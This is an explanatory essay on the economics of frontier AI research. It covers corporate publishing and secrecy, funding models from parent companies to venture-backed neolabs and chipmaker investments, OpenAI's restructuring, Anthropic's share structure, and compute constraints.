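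Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, directly examined the harm to companies when rivals use their research. They studied 3,807 publicly traded American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015, with about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents. They treated a patent's citation of a paper as a sign that the invention had used the science. This let them see whether a company's papers had helped its own inventions or other companies', and they gave more weight to citations from companies that sold similar products.

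Companies had higher stock-market values relative to their assets, and went on to publish more, when their own patents used their research. Both measures were lower when rivals' patents used it. About 0.63 citations by a company's own patents made up for the value lost to one citation by a rival's patent, and about 0.64 made up for the drop in publications. For an average company, one more citation by a rival's patent went with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and one more by its own patents with about 0.3 more.

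A simple correlation could mislead, because a field that suddenly looks promising attracts both more research and more rival patents. The researchers therefore used differences in tax credits for research and development, which change how much rivals patent without changing how promising the science is. This method gave a larger estimate of the harm from rivals, and it produced the estimates of 0.63 and 0.64. The researchers don't claim to have proved cause and effect. They corrected only for citations by rivals, so they may have overestimated the benefit of a company's own use.

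Most outside use of a company's research probably did the company little damage. Among companies with at least one cited paper, other companies' patents cited their work an average of 8.6 times a year, or 3.1 when weighted by how closely the companies competed. But the trend was unfavourable to the companies doing the research. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a summary of the published study, patents in 1990 were as likely to cite a company's own research as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's.

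*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that companies innovate more when universities train people for them, but hardly respond to abstract advances in knowledge alone. It also found that university inventions reduced companies' demand for their own research. The position in AI now looks more like that of the 1920s, since few universities can pay for the compute that large experiments need. This may partly explain why companies are building research labs again. However, none of these studies covers the years of large language models, and patents are a poor guide to a field that spreads much of its knowledge through papers and code.

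### Exploring and exploiting

Companies may neglect research even when no rival would benefit from it. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished exploration (searching among uncertain possibilities) from exploitation (improving and using the best one already known). The two compete for the same money and people. Exploitation usually brings quicker and clearer results, so an organisation that learns from its results will tend to do more of it. March argued that this is likely to be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

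If one team works on making an existing chatbot 5% cheaper to run and another looks for a better kind of model, after three months the first can show a saving, while the second has probably produced some failed experiments. A manager who assigns staff to whatever worked last quarter will keep moving them off the second team, without ever deciding to stop its research. Success can make this worse, because people tend to search less when what they already have is beating their targets.

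An organisation can also explore too much and never get good enough at anything to benefit from what it finds. March's argument rests on simple models of learning and doesn't specify the right balance between exploring and exploiting for a company. Exploration can also happen outside laboratories, as when a product-first company tries an unfamiliar market. A research-first lab is largely exploiting when it trains a bigger version of a model it already knows how to build.

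### Open publishing in the 2010s

A company with a new finding has to decide who else may see it. It can publish the method, patent it, keep it secret, release a working model, or combine these. Publishing helps rivals and takes up researchers' time, but it may also bring the company better recruits, a reputation, and corrections or improvements from outside.

During the 2010s the large AI companies mostly published their research. Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI lab in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, and its researchers published their work. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Apple had kept its AI research to itself, but told a conference in late 2016 that its staff would start publishing too. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the model design on which OpenAI built GPT.

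Recruitment was probably the main reason these companies published their research. The researchers they wanted came largely from universities, where careers depend on papers, and several years without publishing would have made it hard to go back. Publishing also seemed to carry little commercial risk while the companies earned their money from advertising or phones, and few of them sold anything that depended on having a better language model than a rival.

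Publishing research can bring a company prestige. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) begins with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared for predicting the structures of proteins. An unpublished method could hardly have won it. However, reputation doesn't seem to have offset the harm from rivals in the manufacturing companies that Arora and colleagues studied. Citations by rivals were associated with lower company values, even though they are evidence of good science.

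### What changed with GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the main sources of its training data. The company's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, hardware, compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Two months later, Google withheld the size and design of PaLM 2.

OpenAI's 2018 charter had already said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing. But when GPT-4 came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at that point, and that he expected safety to matter more later. His answer is fairly good evidence of OpenAI's motives in 2023, because safety would have been the more flattering reason to give. By then OpenAI was selling ChatGPT subscriptions, so it could lose customers directly if it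 helped a rival build a better model.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. Current and former staff described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. This is consistent with *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which found that published AI research fell somewhat between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that competition may be one cause, and that the lab's move from pure research to housing the Gemini product is probably another. Their figures can't distinguish between the two, because researchers who move to a product team will write fewer papers even if nobody blocks any.

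### What the counts of papers show

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, written at five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors were at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
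|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers, but the companies' papers had about three and a half times as many citations each. Google, including Google DeepMind, had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined.

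Some of the individual figures are shaky. The researchers found papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model". They added work from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so the figure for Meta is probably too low. They also counted research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI as papers. They note that the data seem to leave out OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by nearly three-quarters.

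Even a perfect citation count would measure attention, which goes to famous companies and widely used models as well as to original ideas. Many of the ideas that companies refine also began in universities. A count of published papers leaves out the ones a company held back, and five labs could publish the same number every year while removing everything a competitor would want.

Safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, but most of the company papers on the subject were about aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of all company papers, and 6% of university papers, dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or errors that could bring lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives help explain the low company figure, since companies have little reason to publicise harm from their own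 products. That is plausible, and according to *Wired* the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 over similar pressure on its economic research. But company secrecy can't be the whole explanation when the universities' figure is also low, unless academics are neglecting these areas because they can't get the data.

The evidence for 2026 is more descriptive. Chesterman and Loy say that the leading models are becoming more proprietary and opaque, though their argument is about universities and they don't count papers. The labs still publish documents such as Anthropic's proposal for measuring the pace of AI development. Outsiders can learn something from these about what a lab is doing, but not how to train its models. DeepSeek's paper on R1 disclosed much more.

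### Giving the model away

When a company releases a model with open weights, other people can run and adapt it, but they may not learn what data went into it or how to make the next one. A paper explains the method but doesn't provide the model, and its readers may not have the compute to train one.

Giving away an expensive model makes sense if a company earns its money from something else. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing its Llama models did not undercut its income. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. Xerox had reasoned similarly when it licensed Ethernet cheaply to sell more printers. However, the Llama 2 licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected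 only Meta's largest competitors.

DeepSeek's position was riskier, because it sold access to R1 and any cloud company with enough chips could now do the same. It presumably hoped to gain more from attention, recruits and developers who got used to its models than it lost in sales. Outsiders can't easily check whether that worked, because the benefits don't appear as income from the model. A company that changes its mind can keep its next model closed, but it can't take back weights people have already downloaded.

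### Whether secrecy is worth its cost

The economic case for secrecy follows from Arrow's own argument. If keeping a method private raises the company's share of its value from 20% to 30%, the project in the example goes ahead. Otherwise, nobody does the work and science gains nothing from openness. The safety case for secrecy is that publishing some methods would help people build dangerous systems or help less cautious developers catch up, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published.

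It is less certain how much secrecy protects a company. Staff change jobs, and competitors can study a product as soon as it is on sale. In a field that moves this fast, a company may be able to keep little more than a few months' lead. A publication delay like the one reported at Google DeepMind is therefore easier to defend than permanent secrecy, at least on commercial grounds, because other researchers eventually get the method.

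Secrecy also slows research across the whole field. Arrow pointed out that early in a line of research nobody knows which approach is best, so it helps to try many and to choose the next step using what everyone has learned. Labs that hide their failures from each other will spend money repeating them. Nelson made a related argument against patents on basic science. He argued that fast progress needs many people pursuing competing ideas, which they can't do if patents stop them from working with the science.

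Outside checking also becomes harder, because companies have the records of how people use their systems and where the systems fail, while independent researchers mostly rely on press reports, public tests and whatever conversations become available. Chesterman and Loy add that universities find it hard to reproduce or challenge results from models they can't examine, even as more of their own research depends on those models.

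A rival and an outside checker don't usually need the same information. The rival wants the training method, while someone studying medical errors needs to see what the system told patients. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of usage data and letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection for companies that take part. They compare this to the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions, which carry similar protection. Most commercial secrets would stay private, so companies would find it hard to object on competitive grounds, though they might still worry about what the records would show. The data wouldn't show, for example, whether a model did well on a test because it had seen the questions in training. To check that, an auditor would need the training data, which is among the things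 companies most want to keep private.

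## Who pays for research, and what funders can demand

Arrow expected large corporations, governments and non-profits to pay for most basic research. AI labs have relied on all three, as well as a hedge fund's profits, a chipmaker's cash and, since November 2026, money from ordinary stock-market investors. The funder's terms largely determine how long a lab can go without results and who can overrule its researchers.

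### A parent company: DeepMind under Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company with very little revenue, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders won promises that Google would set up an ethics board and keep the technology out of weapons. For several years the lab mostly chose its own problems, such as the board game Go and the shapes of proteins, while Google covered the losses. DeepMind lost £477 million before tax in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. DeepMind reported a profit in 2020, but its income came from other companies in the same group, so the profit is poor evidence that any outside customer wanted the research.

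A parent company can wait longer than most funders because it doesn't have to sell its stake to benefit from the work. It also has nearly complete control. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the press reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put the combined lab in charge of its most important commercial models. Google kept paying for research, but the unusual freedom DeepMind had had for about nine years shrank when a competitor threatened the business that funded it.

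### Wealthy founders: the Allen Institute and DeepSeek

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up and funded the Allen Institute for AI in 2014. Donors to a non-profit can't take a profit, so the institute never had to find a product in time to repay an investor, but it did depend on one person's interest. Allen's estate continued the support after he died in 2018, but language models have become expensive even for a well-endowed institute. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million for the institute to build open models for scientists. That is a very large grant by academic standards, but only about an eighth of what Discovery Loop, a new startup, raised in its first round in 2026.

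DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded. High-Flyer already owned thousands of Nvidia chips for its trading research. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was American restrictions on chip exports, never money. An owner like this can fund and publish work that has no customer without persuading anyone else. That probably helps explain why DeepSeek was so open about R1. The funding lasts as long as the other business does well and the owner stays interested, and a hedge fund can lose a great deal in one bad year.

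### How OpenAI outgrew its donors

OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges when it started as a non-profit in December 2015. Its backers included Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Reid Hoffman, none of whom would own any of it. Much of the money never arrived. OpenAI later said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

That was enough for a laboratory with a few dozen researchers. But by early 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the systems they wanted to build would need billions of dollars' worth of compute a year. Donors had no financial reason to give more as the costs rose. The founders discussed starting a for-profit company but couldn't agree on who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

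In March 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than to the investors. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation.

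This structure gave investors and staff a financial interest but no vote. The board's voting control proved weaker than it had assumed when it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to run the lab without him, but they would have had very few staff left.

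Later investors asked OpenAI to change its legal form. According to press reports, those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI had proposed ending the non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

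OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The operating company became a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, as Anthropic's do. The restructuring also removed the caps on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest.

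OpenAI can now raise money on fairly ordinary terms. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a single investment about 80 times as large as all the donations to the original non-profit. Donations can still support some AI labs. The Allen Institute, for example, does useful research on grants. But donations couldn't pay for the research OpenAI had chosen, which needed a bigger and more expensive model at almost every step.

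### What Microsoft got from OpenAI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider, so much of the money went back to Microsoft to pay for compute. Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the results of its research. It took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly committed another $10 billion in 2023.

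A cloud company can benefit from such a deal even if its stake never pays off, because the lab is a large customer and its models attract others. Microsoft therefore had good reason to put rights to the technology ahead of votes on the board. Those rights excluded artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when this had been achieved, so in principle it could have denied its largest funder rights to a new system by declaring that the system met the definition.

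The agreement of October 2025 gave that decision to an independent panel and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, whatever the panel concluded. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and in return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider. OpenAI was by then signing large contracts with Oracle and others because it wanted more capacity than one supplier could build. A cloud partner can support a lab for many years, but the lab has to keep buying its services, and the partner has less influence once the lab has other suppliers.

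### How investors price a neolab

A neolab usually has no parent company and no product, so its founders raise money by selling part of the company. The valuation, which is the price an investment implies for the whole company, determines how much of it they have to sell. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the investors got about a sixth of the company. It was the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial outside investment) in Silicon Valley up to that point.

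Investors could not calculate the $12 billion valuation from sales, because there were none. Leonis Capital, a venture firm whose survey 新浪科技 published in Chinese, found that the founders' careers often determine the first valuation. It can then rise because a well-known researcher joins, a supplier promises chips, or other investors want to buy. Oren Etzioni, the first chief executive of the Allen Institute, came to a similar view in a GeekWire article about 12 labs valued at more than $1 billion each. The founders of nearly all of them came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford.

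A high valuation also helps a neolab recruit. Leonis reports that a senior researcher at a big lab may have an offer to stay worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A startup can't match that in cash, but it can offer shares worth as much on paper. This is circular, because the valuation attracts the people who are supposed to justify it. It isn't necessarily foolish, since the startup does gain those researchers even if its valuation is a guess.

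Prices set like this can be hard to compare. Leonis found that Mistral, a French developer with about $400 million in annual revenue, and Skild, a robotics company with $30 million, both had valuations of $14 billion. Only 16 of the 119 labs in its survey had disclosed any revenue.

Founders can also keep control when several investors want to fund them. Press reports in 2025 said that Thinking Machines had given Murati enough votes to outweigh the rest of its board. Investors in such a company can refuse to fund the next round, but they can't easily make the lab change direction before then. If the company is sold, they are usually entitled to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything. If investors with this protection have put in $2 billion and a buyer pays $2 billion, they can take all of it.

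Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues work with the venture firm NEA, which has backed World Labs and other neolabs. According to their paper *The Neolab Wild West* (2026), neolabs raise $50 million to $500 million before they have revenue, and investors must be comfortable waiting five to seven years for a commercial signal. Venture funds typically promise to return their own investors' money in about ten years, so this leaves little time for a second attempt.

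The amount a lab still has to raise matters as much as its current price. Suppose a lab valued at $32 billion needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything, and eventually becomes worth $100 billion. If the new money comes in at the same share price, today's investors get back about 2.1 times their money (100 ÷ (32 + 15)). A lab valued at $1 billion that needs only $0.3 billion more would return about 77 times their money if it also reached $100 billion. Leonis's own figures are 2.5 and 87, presumably because it assumes that later investors pay a higher share price. In either calculation, the $32 billion lab would be a mediocre venture investment even if it reached $100 billion.

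Leonis sorted the 119 labs by how much it costs to test their ideas and how soon a successful result could bring in money:

| Kind of research | Labs | Share of money raised | Funder that suits it, according to Leonis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Costly to test, slow to sell | 60 | 60% | Governments and very rich individuals |
| Costly to test, quick to sell | 24 | 30% | Companies that also benefit in other ways, such as chipmakers |
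| Cheap to test, quick to sell | 26 | 8% | Venture capital |
| Cheap to test, slow to sell | 9 | 2% | Universities and charities |

The sorting depends on Leonis's judgement about unfinished research. Even so, it is striking that a venture firm classified only 8% of the money as belonging to the group best suited to venture capital.

### Payment in chips

Compute typically takes up well over half of a neolab's spending, according to the investment firm Radical Ventures, which also said that guaranteed access to chips limits neolabs more than money does. This gives chip and cloud companies a strong position as investors. Nvidia had a stake in nine of Etzioni's 12 labs and in 34 of Leonis's 119.

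In July 2026 Nvidia bought a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, which said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The lab had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. Nvidia had made a similar deal with Thinking Machines in March.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $4 billion of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $1 billion to make. The chipmaker has paid out $6 billion and received $4 billion, so its $5 billion stake has cost it only $2 billion. Etzioni makes a similar point about Nvidia's investments. However, the chipmaker saves money this way only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If customers are queuing for every chip, it could have sold them to someone else for $4 billion,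 so the stake costs the full $5 billion.

A lab that accepts these terms doesn't usually give up votes, but it does tie its software and experiments to one supplier's machines, and switching suppliers later takes time. Other investors also have reason to be careful about treating Nvidia's investment as a judgement of the research's quality. Nvidia saw some of Safe Superintelligence's secret work before it invested, so it knew more than most people, but it also wanted the lab as a customer.

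### Why biotech investors can pay in stages

Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they have anything to sell. According to Etzioni, a drug that has not yet entered human trials has a less than 10% chance of reaching the market, and getting it there costs about $1 billion over a decade. Yet he cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016, in which more than half failed but the group as a whole created over $100 billion in net value for shareholders.

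Clinical trials help investors limit their losses. A phase I trial mainly checks whether a drug is safe, usually in a small group. Phase II looks for the right dose and for signs that the drug works, and phase III usually compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in many more patients. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug. The company must state in advance what each trial will measure, so investors can agree to pay the next instalment only if the drug passes.

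Suppose a drug's three phases cost $10 million, $30 million and $60 million, and it has a 60% chance of passing phase I and then a 40% chance of passing phase II. If investors pay for each phase only when the drug reaches it, they always pay the first $10 million, but they pay the $30 million only 60% of the time and the $60 million only 24% of the time. On average they spend 10 + 0.6 × 30 + 0.24 × 60, or $42.4 million. If they hand over the whole $100 million at the start and can't get any back, they spend more than twice as much for the same chance of a drug.

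Etzioni argues that neolab investors have taken on biotech's risks without this protection, because they pay in one large round based on a CV. That is right about individual rounds, but some neolabs raise money in steps. Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train AI with much less data and compute, raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October. However, investors have no agreed test to apply between steps. Leonis found that labs' technical milestones differ, are mostly private and can seldom be compared.

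A contract could make funding depend on a test, which wouldn't be very hard to write for some labs. Flapping Airplanes could promise to match a named model using a tenth of the training data. A lab looking for safe superintelligence has no comparable intermediate result that outsiders would accept. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because labs can train for them and because rival models improve quickly. A model that beats every rival in January may be ordinary by June, whereas a drug that does well in phase II is usually still worth testing a year later.

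SoftBank's 2025 agreement with OpenAI made some of the money conditional on a new legal structure. Investors can verify a new structure, or the delivery of chips, far more easily than research progress.

### Thinking Machines and the price of a team

If the research fails, investors may still recover something by selling the team. Leonis argues that this limits their losses, and points to Inflection, Adept and Character, whose leading staff went to larger companies under deals that also licensed the startups' technology. SAP, the German software company, bought Prior Labs outright in May 2026 and committed more than €1 billion to it, according to Joshi and colleagues. Prior Labs had built models for data in tables, which SAP's customers have in enormous quantities.

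The prospect of an acquisition protects investors less than it seems to, because employees can leave without anyone buying the company. Thinking Machines lost Andrew Tulloch, one of its co-founders, to Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. At least two more departures were reported within days. Thinking Machines and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of how Zoph had left. Because OpenAI hired these employees rather than buying the company, it owed Thinking Machines' investors nothing.

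Kahn and Goldman suggest that neolabs lose people partly because established labs can pay more in cash, offer shares that are easier to sell, and have far more chips. However, a neolab with no customers can use nearly all of its chips for research. Some staff at Thinking Machines had been frustrated because they didn't know what products the company planned. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people there said the departures had more to do with money, and that the company had recently dealt with the confusion over products. This is one anonymous view, but it fits the offers that Meta and OpenAI were reportedly making.

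At that point the company had released only Tinker, its tool for adapting other organisations' open models. It had also tried to raise money in late 2025 at a $50 billion valuation, about four times its previous valuation, but according to Leonis it failed. Many startups would have closed after a failed fundraising attempt and the loss of three co-founders.

Thinking Machines instead became more of a product company. In July 2026 it released Inkling, a model with open weights (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). On 6 November it launched Inkling 2 Small, which it designed to work better when customers train it further on their own data, according to 孙 (2026) in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿*. Inkling 2 Small fits well with Tinker, since customers need both a model and a way to adapt it.

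Investors seem to be interested in Thinking Machines Lab again. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, put the raise at $5 billion to $6 billion. Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported that the company was still preparing the round in early November and that about a third of its team had left. If the deal closes on those terms, the company's valuation will have more than tripled despite these departures. Investors would then be paying for more than the founders' CVs, probably for the models, the users and Nvidia's support.

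### Where the other neolabs stand

Safe Superintelligence has kept closest to its original plan. It had no revenue and did not intend to sell products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), which found only 33 LinkedIn users who listed the lab as their employer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that a first product might be near, but press coverage up to early December gives no sign of a release.

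Sources disagree on how much the lab has raised. Etzioni lists $3 billion, 卜 about $2 billion and Globes $7 billion. The $7 billion could include Nvidia's investment, which press reports put at $5 billion. However, 智东西 attributes the $7 billion to the data company PitchBook and says the lab had raised it before Nvidia's deal. Outsiders can't determine which figure is right, because private companies in the United States don't have to publish their accounts.

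AMI Labs and World Labs both develop world models, which learn to predict or generate an environment and not only text. Yann LeCun started AMI Labs after leaving Meta, and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs had raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $5 billion when Etzioni made his list. World Labs began offering paid plans for Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes, in November 2025, although Etzioni later wrote that none of the 12 labs on his list sold anything. World Labs can therefore learn from customers while its research continues. AMI Labs has more freedom to change its approach, but it has to judge its progress without customers.

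Flapping Airplanes was valued at $6 billion in October 2026, four times its January valuation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. It still had no product. Its founders plan to eventually sell technology that makes AI cheaper for other companies, and they are rewriting some of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. They say that even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable. This commercial aim is more definite than those of most neolabs, and a customer could measure whether the company had achieved it.

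Discovery Loop is the newest of these labs. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three long-time Google colleagues to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people, which is about $28 million per person. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was one of the investors and now owns part of the lab that its former staff left to create.

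Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation, and its commercial plans remain undefined, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), a report by HedgeCo Insights. It has begun to share early results with a small group of companies. Dean estimated that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people he had seen elsewhere, but a founder's own estimate after three months is of little use to investors.

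### How much money has gone into neolabs

Published funding totals differ mainly because each source counts different companies. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised $40 billion in total. It defines neolabs as startups seeking long-term technical breakthroughs, typically founded by researchers from leading labs or universities. Leonis counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion raised since 2024. Its list includes Chinese companies, makers of humanoid robots and established developers such as Mistral, which has substantial revenue. Etzioni counted 12 labs that had raised about $30 billion, but he included only companies worth more than $1 billion that he considered to have no product or revenue.

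Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded and helped to fund, received $16.2 billion, more than half of Etzioni's total. Without it, the average per company falls from about $2.5 billion to about $1.2 billion. A single large company can skew any of these totals, so they are a poor guide to what a typical neolab receives.

The two larger counts also come from investors. Radical Ventures co-led Discovery Loop's round and has stakes in World Labs, Periodic Labs and several others. A firm that will later want to sell its shares has a reason to present neolabs as a large and established category. The figures may still be right, and Radical Ventures acknowledges that most neolabs won't reach the frontier. It expects many to end up selling their team or technology, and warns that some of these deals may return little to investors.

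Etzioni also calculated how large a success investors would need. Early investors aim for about ten times their money. If 11 of the 12 labs return nothing, the remaining one has to be worth ten times the combined $127 billion valuation of all 12, or about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI's reported valuation in November 2026, 11 years after it was founded, was just short of that. Investors who bought in earlier at lower prices need a somewhat smaller success, but the calculation explains why they talk much more about OpenAI than about the average startup.

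### Anthropic's public shareholders

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. It initially offered 980 million shares, and the banks used their option to buy another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares, so the sale served almost entirely to fund the company rather than to let early investors leave. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought a further $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price.

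Stock-market investors can't ask the company for their money back. They can only sell their shares to someone else, so the company has no deadline for repaying them. A falling share price may still make it harder for the company to raise more money, and it makes the staff's own shares worth less. Shareholders in most listed companies can also vote out the directors, but Anthropic's can't because of the structure it set out in its October prospectus.

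The public bought Class A shares in Anthropic, which together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general shareholder vote. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with the other 50.1%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic told buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The Class F share pays the founders nothing, but they keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. If most of them can't agree, the Class F votes follow the public's. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

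The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders or the public, chooses most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic created the trust to help it meet its public-benefit duty. The trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. Its four current members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trust's power does not expire, but the founders can overrule it if Anthropic's employees side with them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

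Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which normally have no votes. They also supply much of the compute that Anthropic needs, so their contracts may give them influence that their shares don't. Microsoft had that sort of influence over OpenAI in 2023.

Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and Discovery Loop are all public benefit corporations. This status protects directors who put the company's stated purpose ahead of some profit, but it gives the public very little power to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against that purpose, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by Anthropic's technology can't sue under that rule unless they own enough shares.

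Founder control is fairly common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't prove that founder control improves results, because founders can insist on it only when investors are very keen to back them.

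The share sale gives Anthropic a lot of time, but less than the amount raised suggests. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the sale at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The sale raised $117.6 billion from the public and its partners, before fees, bringing its cash to about $249 billion, less than a third of those commitments. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, who brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's shareholders can't order it to favour products over research, but its computing bills give it a strong reason to do so.

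## How research agendas are set and computing power is shared out

A funded lab still has to decide who can use its chips. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Labs reserve much of their computing capacity well in advance, in Anthropic's case through contracts of one to 20 years, and can't easily get more at short notice. Some of Anthropic's suppliers, such as Google and Amazon, also want chips for their own AI products. Over a few months, a lab can therefore give one project more chips only by taking them from another project or from customers.

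Customers noticed the shortage of computing power in spring 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* describes how Anthropic limited use more tightly on weekday mornings, when American demand peaked, and OpenAI set new daily limits for some subscribers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was better to lose some customers for a while than to bankrupt the company by buying too much compute.

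### From a proposal to the main training run

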